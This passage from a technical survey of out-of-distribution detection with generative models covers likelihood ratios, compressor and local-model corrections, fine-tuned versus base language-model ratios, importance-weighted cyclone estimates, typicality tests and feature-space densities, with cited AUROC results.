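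The argument about coordinates is compatible with all of this, since it concerns perfect models and not how real ones fail. It conflicts only with the idea that a better fit would make density a reliable score for every kind of outlier. A better model would help with outliers that are improbable under the source on the scale being used, but it would still give the black photograph the highest density.

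## Comparing two likelihoods of the same input

Much of an image's log-likelihood depends on features, such as smooth texture, that reveal little about where the image came from. If smoothness raises the log-likelihood by a similar amount under a second model, subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's removes most of this effect. The difference is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first model accounts for the input than the second. The earlier test on drugs and photodiodes instead compared two inputs under one model.

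### What cancels

Suppose two programs return

A(x) = log a(x) + c(x) and B(x) = log b(x) + c(x),

where a(x) and b(x) are the correct likelihoods under two sources, and c(x) is an error that depends on the input but not on the program. However large c(x) is, A(x) − B(x) equals log a(x) − log b(x) exactly.

In practice, the two errors are similar but not identical. If each has a standard deviation of s across inputs and their correlation is r, the error in the difference between the log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). For s = 40 nats, that is 5.7 nats when r is 0.99 but 57 nats when r is 0. The difference has a smaller error than either log-likelihood only when r is above 0.5.

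A change of coordinates doesn't affect the ratio of two models' densities at a point, because it divides both densities by the same local stretching factor. It can, however, give inputs almost any ranking by one model's density, as Le Lan and Dinh proved. For the two-peaked instrument from the first section, the table compares the perfect model of its readings with the single bell curve, on the original scale and after the software stores each reading as a rank.

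| Reading | Perfect model (nats) | Bell curve (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, original scale | 0.7 | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0, original scale | −48.6 | −0.9 | −47.7 |
| +1, stored as a rank | 0 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0, stored as a rank | 0 | 47.7 | −47.7 |

Even on the rank scale, the ratio separates the two readings by about 50 nats.

A ratio is also the best possible outlier score when the distributions of ordinary inputs and outliers are both known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, setting a threshold on the outlier density divided by the ordinary density catches the most outliers possible for a given false-alarm rate. Suppose two groups of inputs each contain 1% of ordinary inputs, but the first contains 20% of outliers and the second contains 5%. Flagging either group causes the same number of false alarms, but flagging the first catches four times as many outliers.

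The outliers' density is usually unknown, so the second model has to approximate it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, describe the raw likelihood as a ratio too, with a uniform distribution over all possible inputs as the second model. Few real outliers look like samples from that distribution, because real text is usually made of sentences and random characters almost never form one.

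### When the errors do not cancel

Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's cancels an error only if both models share it. The gap between each ELBO and the true log-likelihood depends on that model's encoder, so the difference between two ELBOs can be too high or too low and does not bound the true log ratio. Errors from random probes are independent unless the program reuses the probes for both models, and the variances of independent errors add. Exponentiating a noisy log ratio to get the ratio itself also makes the average estimate too high, as described earlier.

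If the second model is too similar to the first, the ratio cancels the useful information along with the errors and stays near 1 for every input. The ratio also does not show whether either model describes the input well. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 1, the log-likelihood ratio at x = 20 favours the second curve by 19.5 nats, although 20 is 19 standard deviations from that curve's mean.

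### A background model for bacterial genomes

Programs that identify bacteria from short pieces of DNA can recognise only the groups they were trained on, and 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences may belong to undiscovered groups. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive network on 250-letter fragments from 10 groups known before 2011. They chose the settings using outliers from 60 groups discovered between 2011 and 2016, then ran the final test with outliers from another 60 groups discovered after 2016.

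The raw log-likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of a fragment's letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unfamiliar fragment could therefore get a high likelihood just because of its mix of letters.

To correct for this, Ren, Liu and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on mutated fragments, typically with 10% to 20% of the letters replaced at random. The mutations destroy many of the patterns specific to a group but roughly preserve the overall mix of letters. They assume each input has a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently. If both networks predict the background equally well, it cancels out of the ratio of their likelihoods, which then depends only on the meaningful part.

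Suppose a network gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each and A and T 0.2 each, except in a ten-letter pattern typical of the training groups, where it gives every letter 0.9. An ordinary fragment contains the pattern, half of which is G or C, and this raises its log-likelihood by 13.0 nats. An outlier lacks the pattern but has 40 more G or C letters in place of A or T, which add 16.2 nats, so it scores 3.2 nats higher. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model that uses the same letter frequencies everywhere, including in the pattern, would reverse the ranking, leaving 13.0 nats for the ordinary fragment and 0 for the outlier.

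But mutations also make the letter frequencies more even. With 15% of letters replaced, the probabilities become 0.29 and 0.21, and the outlier still has 3.3 nats of the advantage it gets from letter frequencies alone. The mutation rate needs tuning because fewer mutations would preserve the frequencies better but leave more of the pattern for the background model to learn.

In the genome test, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.732, and to 0.755 when the background network also had a penalty on large weights. The best of the other methods tested, a variant of a classifier-based score called ODIN, reached 0.697. The gain was modest, and at a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate was still 47%, down from 66%.

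The gains on images were much larger. AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for a model trained on clothing images with digits as outliers, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for a CIFAR-10 model with house numbers as outliers, though the CIFAR-10 result varied noticeably between training runs. These image pairs are unusually favourable because the raw score ranks them almost perfectly backwards, so the ratio has a very large background effect to remove.

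### A compressor as the second model

A background model takes training and tuning. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid both by using an ordinary lossless compressor. A compressor that stores x in L(x) bits acts like a model that gives x a probability of 2 to the power −L(x). Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ m(x) − L(x),

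with both terms converted to bits per dimension. A high S means that the general-purpose compressor does well compared with the trained model, which suggests an outlier.

Measurements in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) show how this subtraction can reverse a ranking. An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 on images of house numbers. The image compressor FLIF averaged 4.19 and 2.93. Subtracting FLIF's figures from the model's gives an average S of −1.07 for CIFAR-10 and −0.80 for house numbers, so the house numbers now look more unusual.

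Both averages are negative because the network predicts even unfamiliar images better than FLIF does. Serrà and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, calling an input an outlier when S is above zero, but at these averages that rule would not flag a typical image of a house number. The score is more useful for ranking inputs, which is how they tested it. The table gives their AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

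| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
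| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The compressor helps most when the outliers are simpler than the training data, and little when they are photographs of similar complexity. Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the ordinary inputs, and the last row shows that with Glow even held-out CIFAR-10 images looked somewhat unusual by comparison. Overfitting may therefore affect the other rows too, and it probably accounts for part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100.

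*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar correction to diffusion models. It finds that an image's complexity mainly affects the terms of the training bound that come from low noise levels.

### A second model that uses only nearby pixels

A compressor is a crude model of local texture. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh replaced it with an autoregressive network that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. They compared this local network with a full network that can use all earlier pixels. They trained both on CIFAR-10, and the scores are in bits per dimension.

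| Test images | Full model | Local model | Advantage of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

Distant pixels help the full model on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on the other datasets. The advantage of 0.13 bits per dimension is about 277 nats per image, which is much smaller than the difference between the datasets' raw scores but has the correct sign.

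Using the ratio as the score raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.969 for house numbers and from 0.602 to 0.949 for faces. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh interpret the ratio as the unnormalised density of a "non-local" model, which covers whatever the local model leaves out. They did not test CIFAR-100, the hardest case in the previous table, because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Their comparison understates the compressor method's performance on faces. Serrà and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.776 for faces, but the comparison lists 0.736 and 0.535, the figures they reported for CIFAR-100.

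As the neighbourhood grows, the local model becomes more like the full model and the useful signal shrinks. In a version trained on clothing, the full model's advantage over the local model with a neighbourhood of one pixel was 0.39 bits per dimension on clothing and 0.04 on digits, a difference of 0.35. The difference was 0.12 with three pixels and 0.09 with five. These averages alone don't establish that one pixel is the best choice, because detection also depends on how much the ratio varies between images.

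### Perplexity as an outlier score for text

Perplexity performs unevenly as an outlier score for language models. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested it on a network trained to summarise BBC news articles, scoring each text by the perplexity of the summary the network wrote for it. The AUROC was 0.909 for Reddit stories and 0.851 for chat dialogues, but 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For a translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets.

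In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarisation test and got similar results, with 0.417 for CNN and the Daily Mail and an average of 0.638 over four sources. One reason is that a summary's perplexity measures how predictable the summary is given the article, not how familiar the article is. For some CNN articles, the network of Ren, Luo and colleagues wrote only "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that could easily have a low perplexity.

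Perplexity also became a worse guide to output quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.256 for BBC articles to 0.068 for chat dialogues. Filtering out bad summaries by perplexity would therefore work least well on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most.

Ren, Luo and colleagues had more success with a ratio. They fitted one bell curve to the network's internal features for BBC articles and another to its features for general web text. The distance to the first curve alone gave an AUROC of 0.651 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Subtracting the distance to the second curve, which amounts to taking a log-likelihood ratio, raised it to 0.828. For the translation model, however, the same correction lowered the AUROC for legal text from 0.511 to 0.389, perhaps because that text shared many words with the training data.

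Perplexity may be good enough for comparing averages over many statements, which is less demanding than deciding whether one text is an outlier. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how far reworded statements lie from a model's training data, and reaches the same conclusions when it uses counts of short word sequences instead.

### Fine-tuned against base language models

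Many organisations take a general language model, the base model, and fine-tune it on their own text. They then already have the two models needed for a ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues divide the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's, so a high value suggests an outlier. These are their AUROC values with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

| Ordinary text | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio |
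|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Requests outside its categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Company emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The value of 0.008 is mostly due to length. At 3 nats per token, a sentence of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood of −60 and a post of 300 tokens has −900, regardless of topic. Length lowers the log-likelihood under both models in nearly the same way, so the ratio largely removes the effect. Perplexity would also correct for length, but not for how predictable the subject or style is.

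The ratio did worse than the plain likelihood on text messages, and a larger model lowered its AUROC further, to 0.810. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. A base model trained mostly on normal language also assigns low probability to such messages, so it represents the outliers poorly. When they replaced it with a model fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of the outliers.

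The ratio also did badly on short questions. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 on one set of general-knowledge questions and 0.13 on another. Values this low mean that the ratio usually ranked the unfamiliar questions as closer to the fine-tuning data than the mathematical questions were. The lack of evidence in short texts doesn't explain this, since it would only bring the values near 0.5.

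Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and calculated the ratio for the answer, which raised the two values to 0.64 and 0.61. Conditioning the answer's ratio on the question raised them further, to 0.74 and 0.75. With a model fine-tuned on law, however, the conditional ratio scored only 0.39 and 0.13 on the same two sets, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.91 and 0.89. A user would need test outliers to tell which version works for a given model.

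Likelihood ratios can also help detect AI-written text, where raw perplexity wrongly flags some human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) corrected the score with a small language model tuned on human text. With the best correction weight, the AUROC against New York Times text rose from 0.838 to 0.992, but the detector became worse at detecting text from different generators.

### Estimating how often tropical cyclones occur

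A likelihood ratio can also correct a deliberately biased sample. Manshausen and colleagues used one to estimate how often tropical cyclones occur near Miami in September. Their climate emulator is a diffusion model that generates snapshots of the global atmosphere from sea temperatures, the date and the time of day. Few snapshots contain a cyclone near Miami, so estimating the frequency by direct counting takes many samples.

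They therefore used guidance. A classifier estimates the probability of a cyclone at the chosen place, and its gradient pushes the generated snapshot towards having one. This made cyclones about ten times as frequent. To undo the bias, each guided snapshot x with a cyclone counts in proportion to its weight:

weight(x) = unguided likelihood of x / guided likelihood of x.

This is importance sampling again. If guidance makes a cyclone snapshot ten times as likely, the snapshot is given a weight of one tenth and counts as a tenth of a cyclone. The average count over all guided snapshots then estimates how frequent cyclones are without guidance. To find the weight, the program runs the probability flow calculation twice from the same snapshot, once with guidance and once without. Both runs use the same denoising network, so many of its errors should cancel.

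The team generated about 4,700 snapshots with guidance and as many without. They counted a cyclone when the classifier's probability exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. The weighted estimate agreed with the direct count to within two standard errors at the lowest threshold and within one at the others. Both also agreed with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but only after the team switched to network parameters averaged over training. With the published parameters, the emulator produced too few cyclones, an error that a likelihood ratio between two versions of the same emulator cannot correct.

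At the strictest threshold, the relative uncertainty was 34% for the weighted estimate and 41% for the direct count. The direct count used only 6 cyclones, which gives an uncertainty of 1/√6, or 41%. The weighted estimate used 38, which would have given 16% if the weights had been equal. The weights were so uneven that the estimate was only about as precise as one from 9 equally weighted cyclones.

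For this small gain in precision, each guided snapshot and its weight took 33 times as much computation as an ordinary snapshot, mostly because of the two likelihood calculations. Direct sampling could reach 34% uncertainty with about 1.45 times as many snapshots, since (41/34)² is 1.45. Manshausen and colleagues put this figure at 2.25, but that would cut the uncertainty by a third, whereas going from 41% to 34% cuts it by about a sixth.

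The weighted estimate compares better with the direct count for rarer events, because the direct count then has fewer cases to work with. If the weighted estimate stayed at 34%, the two methods would perform equally well for events about 23 times as rare. Faster likelihood calculations would also help. Manshausen and colleagues expect the computation required to fall, at best, to twice that of an ordinary snapshot.

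### Unstable weights

The weights were usable only with weak guidance over a narrow range of noise levels. When guidance was strong enough to put a cyclone in practically every snapshot, the weights varied enormously, so the team cut its strength to a tenth. They also compared different ranges of noise levels on 704 snapshots:

| Guidance | Mean log-weight | Standard deviation | Estimated cyclone frequency |
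|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct count) | – | – | 0.017 |
| Noise levels 15 to 20 only | −2.2 | 3.0 | 0.020 |
| All noise levels, same strength | −14 | 131 | 1.33 |
| All noise levels, a tenth of the strength | −100 | 203 | 0.001 |

A frequency of 1.33 is impossible, and a single snapshot dominated both estimates in the last two rows. About 98% of the variation came from terms shared by the guided and unguided calculations, rather than from the classifier's own term. Guidance at low noise levels seems to send the two calculations along different paths, so they evaluate the same network at different points and its errors no longer cancel.

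This failure is easy to spot because the results are absurd, but milder failures may not be. One check that needs no direct sampling is to average the weights of all guided snapshots, with or without a cyclone. The average should be 1, because the unguided probabilities add up to 1. An average far from 1 means that the weights are wrong or that the sample is missing a few rare snapshots with huge weights.

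The estimate was also less reliable for events other than the one used for guidance. For snapshots with wind speeds above thresholds of 12 to 18 metres per second, the weighted estimate was noticeably higher than the direct count. Many of those snapshots had no cyclone, so guidance had done little to make them more common.

### The Antarctic heatwave

In the same study, the raw log-likelihood failed to identify the March 2022 Antarctic heatwave, one of the most extreme weather events on record, when temperatures in part of the continent rose 39 °C above normal. Manshausen and colleagues trained a smaller diffusion model on surface temperatures south of 65°S and calculated the log-likelihood of the observed temperatures. The heatwave's value was ordinary for the time of year. In general, days with more extreme average temperatures did not have lower log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood varied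 mainly with the season and was higher in summer, when temperatures vary less.

A likely reason is that a temperature map contains many values, and an extreme average is only one feature of it. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian from earlier sections, moving an input five standard deviations in one direction lowers its log-density by 12.5 nats. The log-densities of ordinary samples have a standard deviation of 39 nats, so a drop of that size would not stand out.

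Comparing two likelihoods of the same map gave a little more information. The team calculated each day's log-likelihood twice, with sea temperatures set 2 °C higher and 2 °C lower than recorded. The heatwave was more probable with the warmer sea, as expected, and the difference between the two values tended to be larger for larger warm anomalies. But cold extremes were also somewhat more probable with the warmer sea, so this is weak evidence that the model captures how warming changes the odds of a heatwave. The team describes the results as exploratory and largely negative.

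### Classifying by comparing likelihoods

A generative classifier uses the same kind of comparison to choose a label. It calculates the likelihood of the input under each label, multiplies it by how common that label is, and picks the label with the highest result. Ordinary (discriminative) classifiers predict the label directly. Because one network usually supplies all the likelihoods, anything that raises them equally for every label, such as a smooth background, doesn't affect the choice.

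In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether generative classifiers work better than ordinary ones on shifted data. Ordinary classifiers often learn shortcuts. In one set of celebrity photographs, for example, few of the men are blond, so a network can predict hair colour partly from a person's sex and then make more mistakes on blond men. The tests used diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text, all trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means accuracy on data from a new source, on the group with the worst results, or both.

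| Task | Ordinary classifier, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

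The generative classifier did better on all five kinds of shifted data. It also beat three methods designed to prevent shortcuts, although on hair colour the best of them came within half a point. On toxic comments, however, it lost almost 11 points on in-distribution data, which many users would not accept.

The text task allows a fairer test than the image comparisons, which involve networks of very different sizes and designs. It compares two networks with the same architecture and number of parameters. The one trained to predict the label reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, and the one trained to predict the text given the label reached 61.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. Once a shortcut predicts most labels correctly, an ordinary classifier has little left to learn from those examples, whereas a generative model still has to predict the rest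 of the input.

The generative classifier's advantage depends on the data. In a simulation, one feature determined the label, a second feature (the shortcut) agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. When the first feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative classifier barely used the shortcut and did much better than logistic regression on examples where the shortcut failed. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

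The benefit may also depend on the kind of generative model. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built a classifier from an autoregressive image model and did not find the robustness to shift that others had reported for diffusion models. Their model converts an image into tokens before scoring it. In one example, adding noise too faint to notice changed 69% of the tokens and visibly changed the likelihood. Changes that are the same for every label cancel when the likelihoods are compared, but averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies improved accuracy, so at least part of the error differed between labels.

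The main advantage of the autoregressive version is speed. A generative classifier must score the input once for every label, and a diffusion model needs dozens to hundreds of network evaluations for each score. Li and colleagues say their diffusion classifiers require an impractical amount of computation. On a task with 100 labels, Chen and colleagues came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation.

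## Replacing the raw score for outlier detection

Ratio scores need a second model whose errors resemble those of the first. The scores in this section need only one generative model, trained on ordinary data, and do not rely on the rule that a low likelihood marks an outlier. Some still start from the likelihood, while others use intermediate quantities from its calculation, such as the model's prediction errors.

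### The typicality test

House numbers stand out under a CIFAR-10 model because their likelihoods are unusually high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* therefore proposes a two-sided test, based on the idea of the typical set. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

| (1/M) Σ −log m(xᵢ) − H |,

where H is the average of −log m(x) over the training data. A program flags the batch if this score exceeds 99% of the scores of equally large batches drawn at random from held-out ordinary data. The test assumes that the whole batch comes from one source and that an unfamiliar source has a different average log-likelihood.

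In theory, H should be the model's entropy, estimated from the model's own samples, but estimating H from the training images worked better. With a Glow model trained on clothing images, the test flagged 69% of ten-image batches of letters (the NotMNIST dataset) when H came from the training images, and none when it came from samples. The better version therefore measures distance from the usual score of the training images, which is not quite the same as distance from the model's typical set.

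Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the log-likelihoods of two sources have the same standard deviation, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test catches about 6% of single outliers. The average of 10 inputs varies √10 times less than a single input, so the test catches 72% of batches of 10, and 99% of batches of 25. The measured detection rates show a similar pattern, with false alarms on at most 2% of ordinary batches:

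| Glow trained on | Batches from | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches don't help when two sources have the same average likelihood. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces, and the score for the CIFAR-10 images was lower than for held-out faces. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. A different test compared the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels and flagged all batches of ten letters, so the model contained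 information about the difference that the likelihood alone did not show.

A batch test is also unsuitable for finding one outlier among ordinary inputs. The test would flag an input five standard deviations from the usual score if it were tested alone. In a batch of 25, that input moves the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the test catches the batch about 5% of the time.

*The Signal in the Noise* tested the two-sided rule on single images, using a flow trained by flow matching. For a CIFAR-10 model with house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.105 with the raw likelihood to 0.790 with the rule. The rule still ranked some CIFAR-10 images, mostly objects on plain backgrounds, as more unusual than any house number because their likelihoods were very high. With faces as the outliers, the AUROC fell from 0.496 to 0.421. This can happen when the outliers' scores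 cluster more tightly around the usual value than ordinary scores do. For example, if both sets of scores are bell curves with the same centre and the outliers have half the spread, the rule has an AUROC of 0.30.

### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret applies to variational autoencoders and uses the encoder's error as the outlier score:

regret(x) = ELBO after refitting the encoder to x − ELBO with the trained encoder.

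The method assumes that the encoder is further from its best possible output on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues refit only the encoder because a whole model refitted to one image could give that image a very high likelihood, whatever it showed. With the decoder fixed, the limited number of latent variables restricts how much refitting can raise the likelihood.

The pairwise comparisons reported earlier amount to AUROCs of 0.999 for a clothing model with digits as outliers and 0.876 for a CIFAR-10 model with house numbers as outliers, compared with 0.165 and 0.161 for the likelihood alone. Xiao and colleagues argue that variational autoencoders need their own score because the likelihoods from these models differ less between datasets. House numbers scored better than CIFAR-10 by 0.49 bits per dimension under their autoencoder and by 1.40 under Glow. Scores that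 rely on such differences therefore have a smaller signal with variational autoencoders. Reconstruction error does not help, because the autoencoders also reconstructed unfamiliar images well.

The Gaussian model from the section on variational autoencoders, whose encoder is wrong only for inputs above 3, shows how regret can fail. The regret is 9 nats at x = 9 but zero at x = −9, which is equally improbable, because the encoder is correct there. A score based on the encoder's mistakes misses any outlier for which the encoder is accurate. Improving the encoder to get more accurate likelihoods could therefore make this detector worse.

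### Looking for structure in the residuals

If an autoregressive model's predictions are good, the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values) should have no remaining correlation on ordinary images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* assumes that some correlation remains on outliers, and measures it with the Box–Pierce statistic from time-series analysis:

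Q = d × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²).

Here d is the number of values in the image and ρ_l is the correlation between residuals l positions apart, after scaling them to unit variance. For independent noise, Q computed over ten distances averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. In an image with 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at one distance adds 31 to Q. The version for images uses only distances that correspond to vertical neighbours, since the others mostly add noise.

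The model only has to predict the average value of each pixel, which is easier than modeling the whole density correctly. The test can also detect outliers that a typicality test on the same residuals would miss. If the residuals repeat in a fixed pattern but have the usual average size, their sum of squares is typical, but Q is very large.

The table shows the AUROC scores obtained using residuals from PixelCNN++ and from a linear model, which amounts to a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels.

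| Ordinary data | Outliers | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, Q | Linear model, likelihood | Linear model, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The linear model does better than the neural network on three of the four pairs, although it can hardly recognise what an image shows. Correlations between nearby pixels are therefore enough to separate these datasets, so a high AUROC on them is weak evidence that a detector responds to an image's content.

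A harder test in the paper used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and only the non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as the outliers. Q scored 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear model. Fitting the linear model to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder raised the score to 0.84. But on synthetic images with subtler differences in content, no test was consistently best, and the paper suggests that detectors may have to be designed for each problem.

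### Testing the noise vector

A flow turns each ordinary image into a noise vector that should look like thousands of independent draws from one bell curve. *The Signal in the Noise* tests this for single images in two ways. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the D values of the noise vector and compares them with the cumulative distribution Φ of a standard Gaussian:

A = −D − Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/D] × [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

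where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. It is large if the values have the wrong average, spread or shape. The other statistic detects dependence between values. It takes the power spectrum of the vector, which measures the strength of each frequency, and divides its standard deviation by its mean. The result is close to 1 for independent noise and higher if a few frequencies dominate. The outlier score is the higher of the two statistics' percentile ranks among held-out ordinary images.

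With a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. Across 19 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 photographs, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood and 0.69 for single-image typicality. The lowest was 0.60, for changes in contrast. The method wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the network fails to turn those areas into proper noise.

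The paper justifies the test by arguing that a perfect flow turns ordinary data into Gaussian noise and other data into something else. That is true of whole distributions, but it does not guarantee that a single outlier will become unusual noise. Applying the same rotation to all the noise vectors gives another flow with the same likelihood for every image, because rotation does not change a standard Gaussian. Yet a rotation can turn a strongly patterned vector into one that passes both tests. The score therefore depends on both the density a network has learned and how it arranges the noise. In the paper's examples, patterns from the images remain visible in the noise, which probably explains why the test works.

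### Density in a learned feature space

Another option is to measure the density of an image's features instead of its pixels. An encoder h, usually an image-recognition network, turns an image x into a list of features, and a generative model m fitted to the features of ordinary images returns the log density log m(h(x)). A low value still marks an outlier.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that this rule is optimal if outliers are spread evenly over the feature space, because ranking by low density then gives the same order as the ideal ratio of outlier density to ordinary density from the previous section. Real outliers may not be spread evenly, and whether they are depends on the encoder.

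*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* fitted diffusion models to features from eleven encoders. The main test used ImageNet-1K photographs as the ordinary data and images from four other collections as outliers. The table compares the average AUROC of the density estimated by the diffusion models with that of a simpler score, the distance to nearby training images in the same feature space.

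| Encoder | The encoder's training images | Labels used | Feature density | Distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, a much larger collection | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50d | ImageNet-21K | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |

The choice of encoder changes the AUROC by up to 0.31, while the choice of score changes it by at most 0.07. Among diffusion models fitted to DINOv2 features with different settings, those that fitted ordinary images better also detected outliers better. The bell curves fitted to classifier features in an earlier section showed the opposite trend, so this is not a general rule.

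### Has the encoder already seen the outliers?

An encoder trained on a huge image collection may have learned features for the things that later count as outliers. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the density scored 0.99 with ViT and DINOv2 features but 0.87 with DINO and 0.41 with MAE. ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 categories, many of them plants and animals, so earlier exposure could explain part of this difference. It can't explain the gap between DINO and MAE, which learned from the same images by different methods. The result for ResNet-50d also shows that a large training set isn't enough for a high score.

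In a medical test in the same paper, the ordinary data were tissue images without tumours, and the outliers were images with tumours. Features from DINO, trained only on everyday photographs, gave an AUROC of 0.61. Two encoders trained on tissue images gave 0.81 and 0.89. The training data for the first included images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so it almost certainly contained many tumours, though without labels. Good results with such an encoder may not carry over to a disease missing from its training data.

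Outside images are not always necessary, however. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used features from small classifiers trained only on the ordinary dataset and its labels. With CIFAR-10 as that dataset, these features were enough to correct the ranking of house numbers, giving an AUROC of 0.933, whereas the pixel likelihoods of flows have scored around 0.1 or lower.

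The same method failed on a larger problem. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data and similar photographs as outliers, it scored 0.522, close to random guessing. A simple Gaussian with independent features scored 0.709, and the distance to neighbours scored 0.816. The paper suggests that its diffusion model may have been too small or poorly tuned for this dataset.

Neither paper isolates the effect of exposure. That would require removing images like the outliers from an encoder's training set, retraining the encoder in the same way and repeating the test.

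### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

The noise experiment by Kim, described earlier, also uses a pretrained encoder, but only to set how much noise each image receives before a flow scores it:

x′ = x + Gaussian noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ).

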